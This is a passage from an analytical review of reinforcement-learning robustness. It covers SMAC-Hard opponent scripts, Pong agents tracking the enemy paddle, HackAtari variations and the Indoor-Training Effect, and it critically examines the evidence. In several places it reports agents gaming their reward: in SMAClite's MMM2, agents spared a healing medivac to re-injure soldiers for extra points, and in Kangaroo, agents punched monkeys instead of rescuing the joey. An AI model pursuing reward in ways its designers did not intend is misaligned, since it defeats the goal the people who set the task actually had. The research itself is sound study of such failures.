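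### SMAC-Hard

For the full benchmark, Deng and colleagues had language models write the enemy's scripts. The models planned a strategy for each side, turned the plans into Python programs, and revised them after simulated battles. The team adopted an enemy script once the win rates had settled. The game picks among the scripts at random, with equal probabilities by default. Researchers can also edit the scripts or have a learning algorithm control the enemy.

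Deng and colleagues trained five algorithms against the mixed scripts for 10 million steps: three that learn to estimate the value of the team's actions (QMIX, QPLEX and LDSA) and two that adjust their policies directly (MAPPO and HAPPO). In a separate test, they trained every algorithm except LDSA against SMAC's default enemy for the same number of steps, then tested the resulting policies against the mixed scripts.

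Each cell below gives two win rates, in percent, against the mixed scripts. The first is for policies trained on those scripts, and the second is for policies trained only against the default enemy.

| Battle | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | HAPPO | LDSA (first number only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99 / 1 | 4 / 9 | 100 / 10 | 44 / 6 | 100 |
| 8m | 96 / 4 | 9 / 0 | 64 / 5 | 86 / 12 | 97 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 44 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 40 |
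| 8m_vs_9m | 49 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 72 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 0 | 57 / 0 | 63 |
| 25m | 78 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 44 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 13 |
| 2s3z | 41 / 5 | 43 / 0 | 87 / 12 | 75 / 10 | 77 |
| 3s5z | 36 / 3 | 11 / 0 | 72 / 4 | 67 / 7 | 19 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 26 / 0 | 13 |
| 1c3s5z | 96 / 7 | 76 / 0 | 54 / 10 | 98 / 9 | 94 |
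| 3s_vs_3z | 99 / 34 | 99 / 36 | 99 / 41 | 49 / 37 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 79 / 75 | 79 / 51 | 99 / 45 | 15 / 0 | 78 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34 / 53 | 50 / 86 | 94 / 54 | 0 / 0 | 88 |
| bane_vs_bane | 98 / 26 | 23 / 0 | 91 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 82 |
| so_many_baneling | 96 / 0 | 59 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 88 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 76 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 44 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79 / 62 | 50 / 0 | 97 / 34 | 77 / 26 | 91 |
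| MMM | 99 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 88 |
| MMM2 | 28 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 53 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 2 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 |
| corridor | 31 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms won any games against the new scripts after training against the default enemy. On one of these maps, MMM, QMIX beat the default enemy in 98% of games after only 2 million steps. It also beat the mixed scripts in 99% of games after training on them, so they were not too hard for it to learn to beat.

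Some of the other zeros are not evidence of overfitting. In 2m_vs_1z, two marines fight one zealot, a soldier that can attack only at close range. SMAC's default zealot turns towards whichever marine is attacking it, so the marines can win by taking turns attacking. All five algorithms won at least 98% of these games within 2 million steps. The SMAC-Hard zealot chases one marine and ignores the other, so the first has to keep running while the second shoots. No algorithm learned to do this even when it trained against that zealot, so the failure of policies trained against the default zealot doesn't show that their training opponent was the problem.

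The first numbers can also understate what an algorithm could learn. Against the mixed scripts, QPLEX won 99.6% of its games on the 3m map after 2 million steps but only 4% after 10 million. Deng and colleagues mention that the more variable rewards can make some algorithms break down after converging.

### Was it the script?

Deng and colleagues changed both the enemy's script and the game itself between training and the final test. SMAC-Hard converts the maps to a two-player mode and handles both sides' actions in parallel. They report no test of the old policies in the converted game against the default enemy, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new scripts.

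Changes of this kind can lower reward sharply. Michalski and colleagues trained policies in SMAClite and ran them in SMAC, where the enemy follows the same attack-move order. On 3s5z, the average total reward fell from 20 to 8.96. The two programs differ in details such as how units avoid collisions and whether attacks take time. SMAC also deducts reward when enemies regain health, so the drop may exaggerate how much worse the policy played. Kim and colleagues largely avoid the problem by keeping the battle fixed and varying only how the enemy behaves. The collapse they saw is therefore clearer evidence that the single script is to blame than most of SMAC-Hard's zeros are.

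The battles between stalkers and zealots point in the opposite direction. Stalkers are faster than zealots and can shoot from a distance, so they can win by kiting, or alternately retreating and firing. Deng and colleagues argue that three stalkers can beat three default zealots by simply attacking, but must learn to kite to beat five. Since kiting exploits the zealots' slowness rather than their script, it should also work against new scripts. QPLEX's win rates in the test fit this explanation, rising from 36% against three zealots to 51% against four and 86% against five. MAPPO's rose too, but less steeply. QMIX did best against four zealots, and HAPPO fell to zero against both four and five.

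In 3s_vs_5z, QMIX and QPLEX did better against the mixed scripts after training only on the default enemy than after training on the mixture. QPLEX won 86% of games in the first case and 50% in the second. Agents can evidently learn a general skill from a single script if the battle is too hard to win with simple tricks, and they can learn it less well from a mixture that makes learning unstable.

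### Later results on SMAC-Hard

Newer algorithms have made progress against the mixed scripts. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced an algorithm that also uses what happens on the following step when it adjusts the probability of an action, and compared it with six others on six SMAC-Hard maps. After 10 million steps, MARPO won 74.3% of games on 10m_vs_11m, compared with 65.2% for QMIX, the next best. It won 87.2% on 3s5z and at least 94% on each of the other four maps. QPLEX again did very badly on 3m, winning 5.7%, so its collapse was not limited to the original experiments.

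These results show that a learner can handle several scripts at once, at least on those maps. The six maps don't include the ones where Deng and colleagues' algorithms performed worst, such as 27m_vs_30m and 2m_vs_1z. Wu and colleagues also trained and tested on the same mixture, so a policy could score well by learning a good reply to each script. Rafieioskouei and colleagues have since extended SMAC-Hard with opponents produced by learning algorithms, so researchers can test against a wider range of behaviour.

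### When the fixed opponent is the whole task

SMAC's rules support the objection that exploiting a fixed opponent isn't a mistake if the policy will never meet another one. Rashid and colleagues define the goal as winning as many games as possible, and they forbid changes to the map files or the AI's difficulty. Under those rules, two marines that take turns distracting a zealot are playing correctly, and so is a team that hides until the enemy gets stuck. SMAC-Hard tests these policies on a task they weren't trained to do.

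Rashid and colleagues say that they designed SMAC's battles to require skills such as kiting and concentrating fire, and they hoped the benchmark would measure progress in cooperation between agents. However, a team that wins by hiding earns the same score as a team that wins with those skills. The win rate accurately measures how often a policy beats the scripted enemy, but it is a poor measure of how well the agents cooperate.

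Michalski and colleagues found a similar mismatch in SMAClite's version of MMM2, where the enemy has a medivac, an aircraft that heals its soldiers. The agents learned to leave the medivac until last, and even to stop shooting at wounded soldiers while it healed them, so that they could earn more reward by injuring the same soldiers again. This would be a poor tactic in a real battle, but it was an excellent response to that enemy and scoring system, earning an average total reward of 24.63 on a scale meant to end at about 20.

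The strength of the objection depends on how likely the policy is to face a different opponent. In the invented payoff table, let p be the probability that the enemy shoots at the nearest target. The policy that always drops back wins a fraction p + 0.2(1 − p) of its games, and the policy that waits wins 0.9, so dropping back is better only if p is above 0.875. If a researcher cares only about the score on SMAC, p is 1, and waiting would lose one game in ten. But p is much lower if the goal is to train agents that can fight an unfamiliar army, and the same training has then produced the wrong policy.

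## The case that policies learn shortcuts even in randomised games

A game can vary its starting positions, disturb the agent's actions and change its opponents, and still leave one cue that always predicts the right action. Some researchers therefore argue that randomness removes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the cue and the right action. A policy that relies on such a cue still responds to what it observes in the game, so a test for policies that act only on elapsed time won't detect it.

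In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, layouts vary from level to level, but in training the coin always sits at the far end. Agents trained this way learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, as Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) recall in *HackAtari*. More layouts wouldn't have helped, because the coin would still have been at the end of every level.

### The enemy's paddle in Pong

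In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. A simple script moves the enemy's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that agents can learn to position their own paddle based on where the enemy's paddle is rather than where the ball is.

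A small formula shows why the reward doesn't discourage this. Let e be the enemy's height and b the ball's, and suppose the policy moves its paddle to

w·e + (1 − w)·b,

where w is the weight it gives to the enemy. A policy with w = 0 looks only at the ball, and one with w = 1 looks only at the enemy. While e equals b, the formula gives b whatever w is, so every policy returns the ball and earns the same reward.

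If the enemy freezes, the aim is off by

w·e + (1 − w)·b − b = w(e − b).

Suppose the enemy stops 40 pixels from the height at which the ball arrives, and the agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. If the policy gives the enemy's position a weight of w, the paddle is off by 40w pixels, so it misses the ball when w is above 0.2. A policy with w = 0.25 plays the ordinary game perfectly, but here it is 10 pixels off and loses the point.

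A real enemy lags a little behind the ball, so e and b are never exactly equal. But with a lag of 5 pixels, even a policy with w = 1 misplaces its paddle by only 5 pixels and still reaches the ball. Small lags therefore produce no training signal to reduce w.

Sticky actions and random starts don't help either, because they don't change the opponent's script. A delayed move may send the ball at a different angle, but the opponent still follows it. Training against ten different opponents wouldn't help if all ten followed the ball.

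An opponent that sometimes stood still would break the link. If it froze in one rally out of ten and ended up 40 pixels from the ball, every policy with w above 0.2 would lose those rallies. Training would therefore push w down, but not below 0.2, because a policy at that value would still return every ball. Gaps of 80 pixels would lower that limit to 0.1.

The formula doesn't predict which w an agent will learn in the ordinary game. Every w earns the same reward, so what the agent learns must depend on something else, such as the network's design or how the game is encoded as input.

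### What saliency maps can and can't reveal

An early attempt to find out what Pong agents look at used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of a frame at a time and measured

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the list of numbers that the network converts into probabilities for each action. A region with a high S has a large effect on what the agent does next.

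Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But saliency maps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent attended to very little except its own paddle, and not even to the ball. They concluded that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and that it had overfitted to that opponent. Such a strategy would be closer to replaying a memorised sequence than to following the opponent's paddle.

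The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers blurred only the current frame and the agent had a memory that carried information over from earlier ones. If the agent had already predicted where the ball would arrive, it could ignore the ball in the latest frame and still play sensibly. In a preliminary test consistent with this, shrinking the memory's contents by 1% changed the agent's choices most just before the ball reached the paddle.

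Greydanus and colleagues also planted a shortcut. They trained networks to copy an expert's moves in three games and added a few pixels to the top of each frame that showed the expert's most likely move. Control networks saw random values in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps also helped when 31 students compared two Breakout agents. Without maps, 35.5% of the students judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, and with maps, 58.1% did.

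A planted hint is an easy case because an agent has no legitimate reason to look at it. But a good Pong player might look at the enemy's paddle to work out how to hit the ball past it. Delfosse and colleagues found that the maps for their Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for a skilled player. When the researchers hid the enemy, the agents couldn't catch the ball. The maps correctly showed which objects mattered to the agents, but not how the agents used them.

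### Reading the rules and editing the game

The same researchers also built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, then calculates relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. A small network chooses an action from those relations. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of explicit tests on the relations. This let them see that the agents were relying on the enemy's paddle. They fixed this by removing the enemy from the distance calculations, which forced the agents to use the ball.

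Most networks have no such rules to read, so researchers have to change the game and see how the network plays. HackAtari is a collection of modified Atari games for this purpose. The original source code isn't public, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues change numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the enemy's paddle, but the game immediately overwrites any change to cell 50, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

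The LazyEnemy variation tests the shortcut in Pong. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program writes the enemy's previous height back into memory at each step, so the enemy stands still until the agent hits the ball. StoppedCars halts all the traffic in Freeway. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs through a level to rescue her joey, and NoDanger removes the monkeys that punch her and the coconuts that fall on her. All three changes should make the games easier.

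### How trained agents scored

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used an expanded version of HackAtari to test six algorithms: DQN, three of its successors (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and two that adjust a policy directly (PPO and IMPALA). The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25. The researchers tested them on the variations without further training and kept sticky actions on. The paper lists 32 variations across 17 games, though in one place it gives the number as 30.

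The table shows the scores in Pong. The agents' scores are averages of the middle half of their results, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad games.

| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, shown only the objects | 18 | 12 |
| People in the study | −15.2 | −12.2 |
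| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing badly, despite training with sticky actions. Blüml and colleagues measure such changes relative to random play. PPO scored 38.6 points above random play in the original game and 5.6 points above it against the lazy enemy, so it lost 85% of its advantage. IMPALA lost only about 10%, and may not have lost anything given the uncertainty in its two scores.

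The "shown only the objects" row is for a version of PPO that saw the game with the background masked out. It could still see the enemy's paddle, yet it scored 12 against the lazy enemy, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO. So an agent doesn't always learn to depend on a cue that is available and reliable, as the formula would suggest, since the reward doesn't determine w.

It's unclear why IMPALA did so well. Blüml and colleagues suggest its network design at one point, and its method of collecting data and its smoother updates at another. The main text implies that PPO used a simpler network than IMPALA, but an appendix describes PPO's network as IMPALA-style. If the appendix is right, the network can't explain why the two performed differently in Pong.

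All six algorithms did worse on average across the full set of variations. IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert human players, but it lost more than half its advantage over random play on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people. A few scores rose. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score went from about 167,000 to 878,000.

### Did people find the games easier?

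An agent might score lower on a modified game because the game had become harder, so Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, although one passage in the paper gives 134 instead of 128. Each person played one game, practising for 10 to 15 minutes, then playing the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15.

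People did better on 13 of the 15 variations than on the original games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist with added police cars and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze. Agents did much worse than people on that maze too, with PPO's score falling from 7,225 to 357 and people's from 997 to 674.

The study is good evidence that most of the variations aren't harder for people, but everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The participants were also beginners, and in Pong they lost heavily in both versions. Their average of −12.2 against the lazy enemy was only slightly better than PPO's −15. With about eight people per game, the three-point improvement in Pong could easily be due to chance.

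However, there is reason to think LazyEnemy is easier even without the study. The enemy stands still only while the ball is moving toward the agent, so the ball is no harder to return and the enemy has less time to prepare for the next shot.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar pictures

A policy that hasn't relied on a shortcut might still fail on a variation that is easier for people, because the game looks unfamiliar. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the ball and paddle were turned red, but was 413 when the bricks were turned red. The network had to recognise the ball, and its training had included no red ones. People have seen balls of many colours before they play Breakout, so their ability to cope with the change doesn't show that the network learned the wrong strategy.

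The StoppedCars result is also hard to interpret. PPO made 31 successful crossings in the original Freeway but only about 8 when the cars stopped, while people improved from 18 to 36. PPO made 39 in another variation, which seems from its name to stop the cars at the edge of the screen. It could evidently cross without moving traffic, so the problem may have been where the cars stopped. The policy may wait for nearby cars to pass, which would work in the original game because they always do, but would leave the chicken waiting forever beside a stopped car. A nearby car is a good reason to wait in the original game, whereas the enemy's paddle in Pong never determines the right position.

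For comparison, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues measured in 2024 how well PPO agents performed when trained on the variation itself for 10 million frames.

| Variation | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
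| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo, NoDanger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

PPO learned to beat the lazy enemy when it trained against it, so it can learn to play Pong without the usual cue. The low score in the middle column must therefore come from what the agents learned in the original game. The same reasoning applies to the one-armed boxer and the new maze, although those changes don't isolate a particular cue.

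Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are different, because PPO scored nothing on their variations even after training on them. Kangaroo's NoDanger variation removes the monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents could score 4.5 times as much by punching monkeys as by pursuing the goal in the game's manual, rescuing the joey. The agents trained on the original had correctly learned what the score rewarded, and the variation took most of those points away. PPO agents did learn to reach the joey in a version without dangers where the kangaroo started on a random floor, and so was sometimes much closer to the joey. In the 2025 experiments, all six algorithms fell from thousands of points to fewer than 100 in NoDanger while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431, but this reflects the scoring more than misleading cues.

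LazyEnemy is the most informative of these tests because it changes so little. The paddles and the ball look the same as before, and only the combination of their positions is new. But in the original game, an agent rarely sees the ball coming towards it at one height while the enemy is at a very different one, so a network might react badly to this even if it had not been following the enemy.

The direction of the misses could show whether the policy relies on the enemy's position or is merely confused. A policy with w = 0.5 should aim 20 pixels too high when the enemy freezes 40 pixels above the ball, and 20 pixels too low when it freezes 40 pixels below. The errors should form a line with a slope of w when plotted against e − b. If the policy is confused, its errors needn't depend on the enemy's position. A final score of −15 doesn't show the direction of the misses, so it can't distinguish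 between these possibilities.

The other evidence suggests that agents do learn the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues could read the rules that SCoBots learned, saw that they used the enemy's position, and corrected the behaviour by removing that information. Their ordinary agents also failed when the enemy was invisible, although this picture too was new to them. Many Pong agents therefore probably follow the enemy to some extent, but the published scores don't show how large w is.

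Tests of this kind can also only detect reliance on cues that someone thinks to change, so an agent that passes LazyEnemy might still rely on another cue. Blüml and colleagues add that as HackAtari becomes popular, researchers may produce agents that overfit to its variations. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer version of the Atari platform designed to be fast and easy to modify, may at least reduce the work of creating new variations.

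### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Blüml and colleagues found that giving agents a list of objects helped to some extent, as it should if part of the problem is how networks interpret pictures. The object-based SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance of any agents tested, at 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Changes of colour had very little effect on agents that received symbolic descriptions of the objects. But most changes to how a game played still caused large drops in all the object-based agents.

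Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that the usual object lists are unhelpful because they give positions as screen coordinates. A prize just to the right of the player has different coordinates in every part of the level, so the agent must learn to move right in each part separately. They instead measured positions and speeds relative to the player. They trained agents on each kind of input in 13 Atari games, using the same type of network, and tested them on unseen HackAtari variations. The agents with screen coordinates lost 30% of their score, while those with relative positions lost 4%.

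The agents with relative positions were also better at the original games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, they scored 1.10, compared with 0.54 for agents with screen coordinates and 0.69 for an agent that learned from pixels. Their 4% loss isn't directly comparable with the 20% for SCoBots, because the researchers used a different set of games and calculated the loss from the lowest possible score instead of from random play.

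Relative positions don't remove the shortcut in Pong. If the agent's paddle is at height p, the agent now receives e − p and b − p. Combining them with the same weights as before gives

w(e − p) + (1 − w)(b − p) = w·e + (1 − w)·b − p,

which is the distance from the paddle to the same target. The error when the enemy freezes is still w(e − b), and every value of w still earns the same reward while the enemy tracks the ball. An agent might happen to learn a lower w from inputs in this form, as PPO may have done when it saw only the objects, but the reward doesn't require it to.

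Hiding the enemy from the agent throughout training would remove the shortcut, but it would also prevent the agent from aiming its shots away from the enemy, which is a legitimate use of the enemy's position. Training against an enemy that sometimes stands still avoids this problem, because the agent can still see the enemy but can no longer rely on its position to find the ball.

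## The case for training without the randomness

Freezing Pong's enemy in some rallies would weaken a shortcut, but it would also make the results of ordinary play less consistent. Sticky actions, random starts and mixed scripts have the same drawback. The more the result of a move varies from game to game, the more games an agent needs before it can tell a good move from a lucky one. An agent that trains without this randomness might therefore learn more in the same time, and might then outperform an agent that trained with it, even when both play the randomised game.

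Training without the randomness can improve play in the noisy game only for learners that fall short of the best policy, which includes nearly every agent trained in practice. A learner that always found the best policy for its training game would gain nothing by training elsewhere, because training in the noisy game would already give it the best policy for that game.

### Clean training, noisy test

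The main experimental support comes from *The Indoor-Training Effect*, which Bono and colleagues published in 2025 in the proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used their small Pac-Man and versions of Pong and Breakout that they also wrote from scratch. In Pong, the agent gains 500 points for getting the ball past a computer-controlled paddle, loses 500 if the ball gets past its own paddle, and loses 1 for each step. In Breakout, it bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

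For each noisy game, the researchers compared noise-trained agents, which practised in that game, with clean-trained agents, which practised in the same game without the added noise. They tested both in the noisy game. The paper's title refers to a tennis player who learns on an indoor court and then plays better in the wind than someone who learned outdoors.

Bono and colleagues count 60 versions of the three games. Their totals fit this breakdown:

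| Game | Layouts | Script of the other character | Added noise | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 | RandomGhost, or FollowingGhost at two settings | none, low or high | 27 |
| Pac-Man | 3 | TeleportingGhost at two settings | none | 6 |
| Pong | 2 | RandomPaddle, or FollowingPaddle at two settings | none, low or high | 18 |
| Breakout | 3 | no opponent | none, low or high | 9 |

Eighteen of the 60 are the clean games themselves, so the number counts games and not successes for clean training.

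*Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, defines the characters. The FollowingGhost moves closer to Pac-Man with probability 0.3 or 0.6, and otherwise picks one of its other legal moves at random. At the lower setting the name is misleading, because in a corridor, where the ghost can only go forwards or backwards, it approaches Pac-Man on 30% of steps and retreats on 70%. The TeleportingGhost usually moves like the RandomGhost, but with probability 0.2 or 0.5 it picks one of the four directions without checking for walls. If it hits a wall, it teleports to a random square. In a corridor, at the 0.5 setting, it teleports on one step in four.

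The "following" results may not all have come from this ghost. Captions in both versions of the paper call it a DirectionalGhost, which the earlier version describes as favouring a fixed direction, such as right. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* describes ghosts that moved up and down more often than sideways.

### How the agents learned

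Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two old algorithms that keep a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for each action in each state. The entry estimates the total future reward. After every move, the agent adjusts it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, and in Q-learning it is the action with the highest entry. The learning rate α was 0.05, so each update moved the entry a twentieth of the way towards the new estimate.

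An agent also has to try actions that don't look best. Bono and colleagues used two methods for this. One picks an action completely at random with a small fixed probability. The other, Boltzmann exploration, can pick any action but favours those with higher entries. Each agent trained for 1,000 games and played ten test games after every ten training games. The researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

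### The noise formula

Before each game, Bono and colleagues changed the transition function. If p_ij is the original probability of moving from state i to state j after a given action, the new probability is

(|S| p_ij + δ_ij) / (|S| + Σ_j δ_ij),

where |S| is the number of states. Each δ_ij is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise or 0.5 for high noise. The draws stay fixed for the whole game, but the game still uses the resulting probabilities to pick a next state at random on every step.

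Suppose the game has 1,000 states and the ghost has two legal moves, each with probability 0.5. Each legal result contributes 500 to the numerator, so adding a δ of 0.1 or even 0.5 hardly changes it. But the other 998 states, which the rules make unreachable in one step, also receive a δ each. Each of these transitions is very unlikely, but their combined probability is much larger. The noise therefore leaves the odds between legal moves almost unchanged and mainly adds moves that the rules forbid. In one illustration from the earlier version, Pac-Man and the ghost both jump to the right-hand corners of the maze in a single step.

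About half the draws are negative, which would give some forbidden transitions negative probabilities. Bono and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. If their program replaced negative values with zero and rescaled the rest, forbidden jumps would happen on about 4% of steps with low noise and 17% with high noise, however many states the game has. If it dropped the minus signs instead, the figures would be about 7% and 29%. The paper therefore leaves the amount of noise in these games uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

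### The clean Pac-Man is still random

In the "noise-free" Pac-Man, the ghosts already move at random, so a memorised list of moves would fail there just as it would in the noisy version. The experiment therefore compares a game whose randomness follows the rules with one in which the characters also jump across the board, rather than a predictable game with an unpredictable one.

This may explain why the result looks so different from Hausknecht and Stone's, where the network that evolved without noise proved fragile. Their clean Atari games were fully deterministic, so a network could do well by memorising. An agent has much less opportunity to do that in clean Pac-Man.

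Breakout is a better test of training in a predictable game. It has no opponent, and Bono and colleagues mention nothing in the clean version that moves at random. Agents trained on that version still did better in noisy Breakout than agents trained with the noise. But exploration took the agents off any fixed path, and they chose actions from a table organised by state, so they couldn't base their choices on how much time had passed. The result doesn't show what a neural network would learn in the same game.

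### What Bono and colleagues found

The clean-trained agents outperformed the noise-trained ones in all the comparisons that the paper presents as its main results. In the Pac-Man maze v4 with a RandomGhost, they did better at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration methods, and the gap lasted until training ended. They also did better in all three mazes with the FollowingGhost, in both Pong layouts, and in the two Breakout layouts shown.

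Agents trained against the RandomGhost also did better against the TeleportingGhost than agents trained against the TeleportingGhost itself. This ghost's script is part of the game, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the noise formula, although teleporting is again a jump that ordinary ghosts can't make. The up-and-down ghosts that MIT News describes are better evidence on this point because they moved normally.

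The effect isn't universal. When Bono and colleagues compared how agents explored, they included a Pac-Man game with a RandomGhost in which the agents trained with noise did better. They don't report how many games favoured each group of agents.

They also show the rewards only as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine. They report p < 0.001 for the main comparisons, but with 500 agents in each group, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce that result. The error bars are too small to see, though according to the captions they show the standard deviation across the 500 agents. Such a small standard deviation is hard to believe if each score is an average of ten games, since turning one win into a death lowers that game's score by about 700 points and the average by 70. The bars may instead show the uncertainty in the mean of all 500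 agents, which would be much smaller.

The Pong results with different opponents have a more serious problem, because the paper is inconsistent about which opponent the agents trained against. According to the main text, the successful agents trained against the RandomPaddle and were tested against the FollowingPaddle, which follows the ball with probability 0.3 or 0.6 and otherwise moves at random. The caption beneath the results and most captions in the supplement reverse the two opponents. If the captions are right, training against a more predictable opponent helped, which fits the view, but if the main text is right, the result counts against it, so the result supports neither side until someone resolves the discrepancy.

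### Why noise could slow learning

Bono and colleagues suggest that agents learn the rules of the game more easily without noise. A rough calculation, which is an inference and not something they tested, shows how much harder noise could make this learning.

Suppose two actions have average results that differ by Δ, and the result of each varies from try to try with standard deviation s. If the agent tries each action n times, the difference between its two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). This equals the true difference when

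n = 2s²/Δ².

At that point, the agent ranks the actions correctly about 84% of the time. To get there, it needs 2 tries of each action if s = Δ and 200 if s = 10Δ, so results that are ten times as variable require a hundred times as many tries.

Suppose noise in Pac-Man kills the player in one game out of ten, whatever the agent does next. Dying loses 200 points, so this alone gives the score a standard deviation of s = 200 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 60. If one route collects an extra pellet, worth 20 points, the agent needs about 18 tries of each route to detect the difference. If one route only saves a step, worth 1 point, it needs 7,200. Most positions probably don't come up nearly that often in 1,000 games.

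The constant learning rate is a second obstacle. An estimate that always moves a twentieth of the way towards the latest result gives older results less and less weight, so it never becomes more accurate than an average of about 39 results. If s = 10Δ, the agent will keep ranking the two actions wrongly about a third of the time, however long it trains. Bono and colleagues describe the agents as having converged by 1,000 games, but with a constant learning rate, a reward curve can level off well below the best possible score.

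Clean training avoids both obstacles, but it helps only if the agent learns the right thing. The noise in these experiments has an unusual property that makes this likely. Averaged over many games, it does roughly the same thing whatever the agent does: with some probability, ε, the game jumps to a state chosen at random. The value of an action is then approximately

(1 − ε) × (its value if no jump happens) + ε × (the average value of a random state).

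The last term is the same for every action, so it can't change which one is best. The jumps can still matter indirectly, because a plan that takes many steps is more likely to be interrupted. But an action that is clearly best in the clean game will usually be best in the noisy one too, and an agent can find it more quickly in the clean one.

### When clean training should fail

Noise that punishes some actions more than others can change which policy is best. For example, an agent might have to choose between a 10-step path along the edge of a cliff and a safe 14-step path further inland. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. Without noise, the cliff path is better by 4 points. If wind blows the agent over the edge on 1% of its steps along the cliff, it falls on nearly 10% of its trips and loses an average of almost 10 points per trip to falls. The inland path is now better,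 but training without wind would still favour the cliff path.

More training without wind would only strengthen a Q-learning agent's preference for the cliff path. A SARSA agent might do better, because its updates use the actions it actually takes. If its own random moves sometimes take it over the edge in training, it can learn to keep away from the cliff, with exploration replacing the missing noise.

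Games contain hazards like the cliff, such as the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert, which is more dangerous with sticky actions than without them. A designer who wants to train without noise therefore first needs to know whether the noise changes the best action, and finding out may require solving the noisy game. In a video about the paper, Bono and colleagues say they don't yet have a way to design training games that produce the effect.

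### The exploration analysis

Bono and colleagues looked for a way to predict which agents would win. Of all the state-action pairs tried by a clean-trained agent and a noise-trained agent, they calculated D, the percentage that only one of the two had tried. D was higher on average in the games where the noise-trained agents won. When both kinds of agent had tried nearly the same pairs, the clean-trained ones did as well or better.

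This makes sense for agents that learn from a table. The noise formula covers only states that the game can reach through legal moves, so an agent trained without noise could have visited any of them during training. Its table has a useful entry for a state it has visited often, but it has to guess in a state it has never visited. The authors compare it to a tennis player who practised only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand in the wind.

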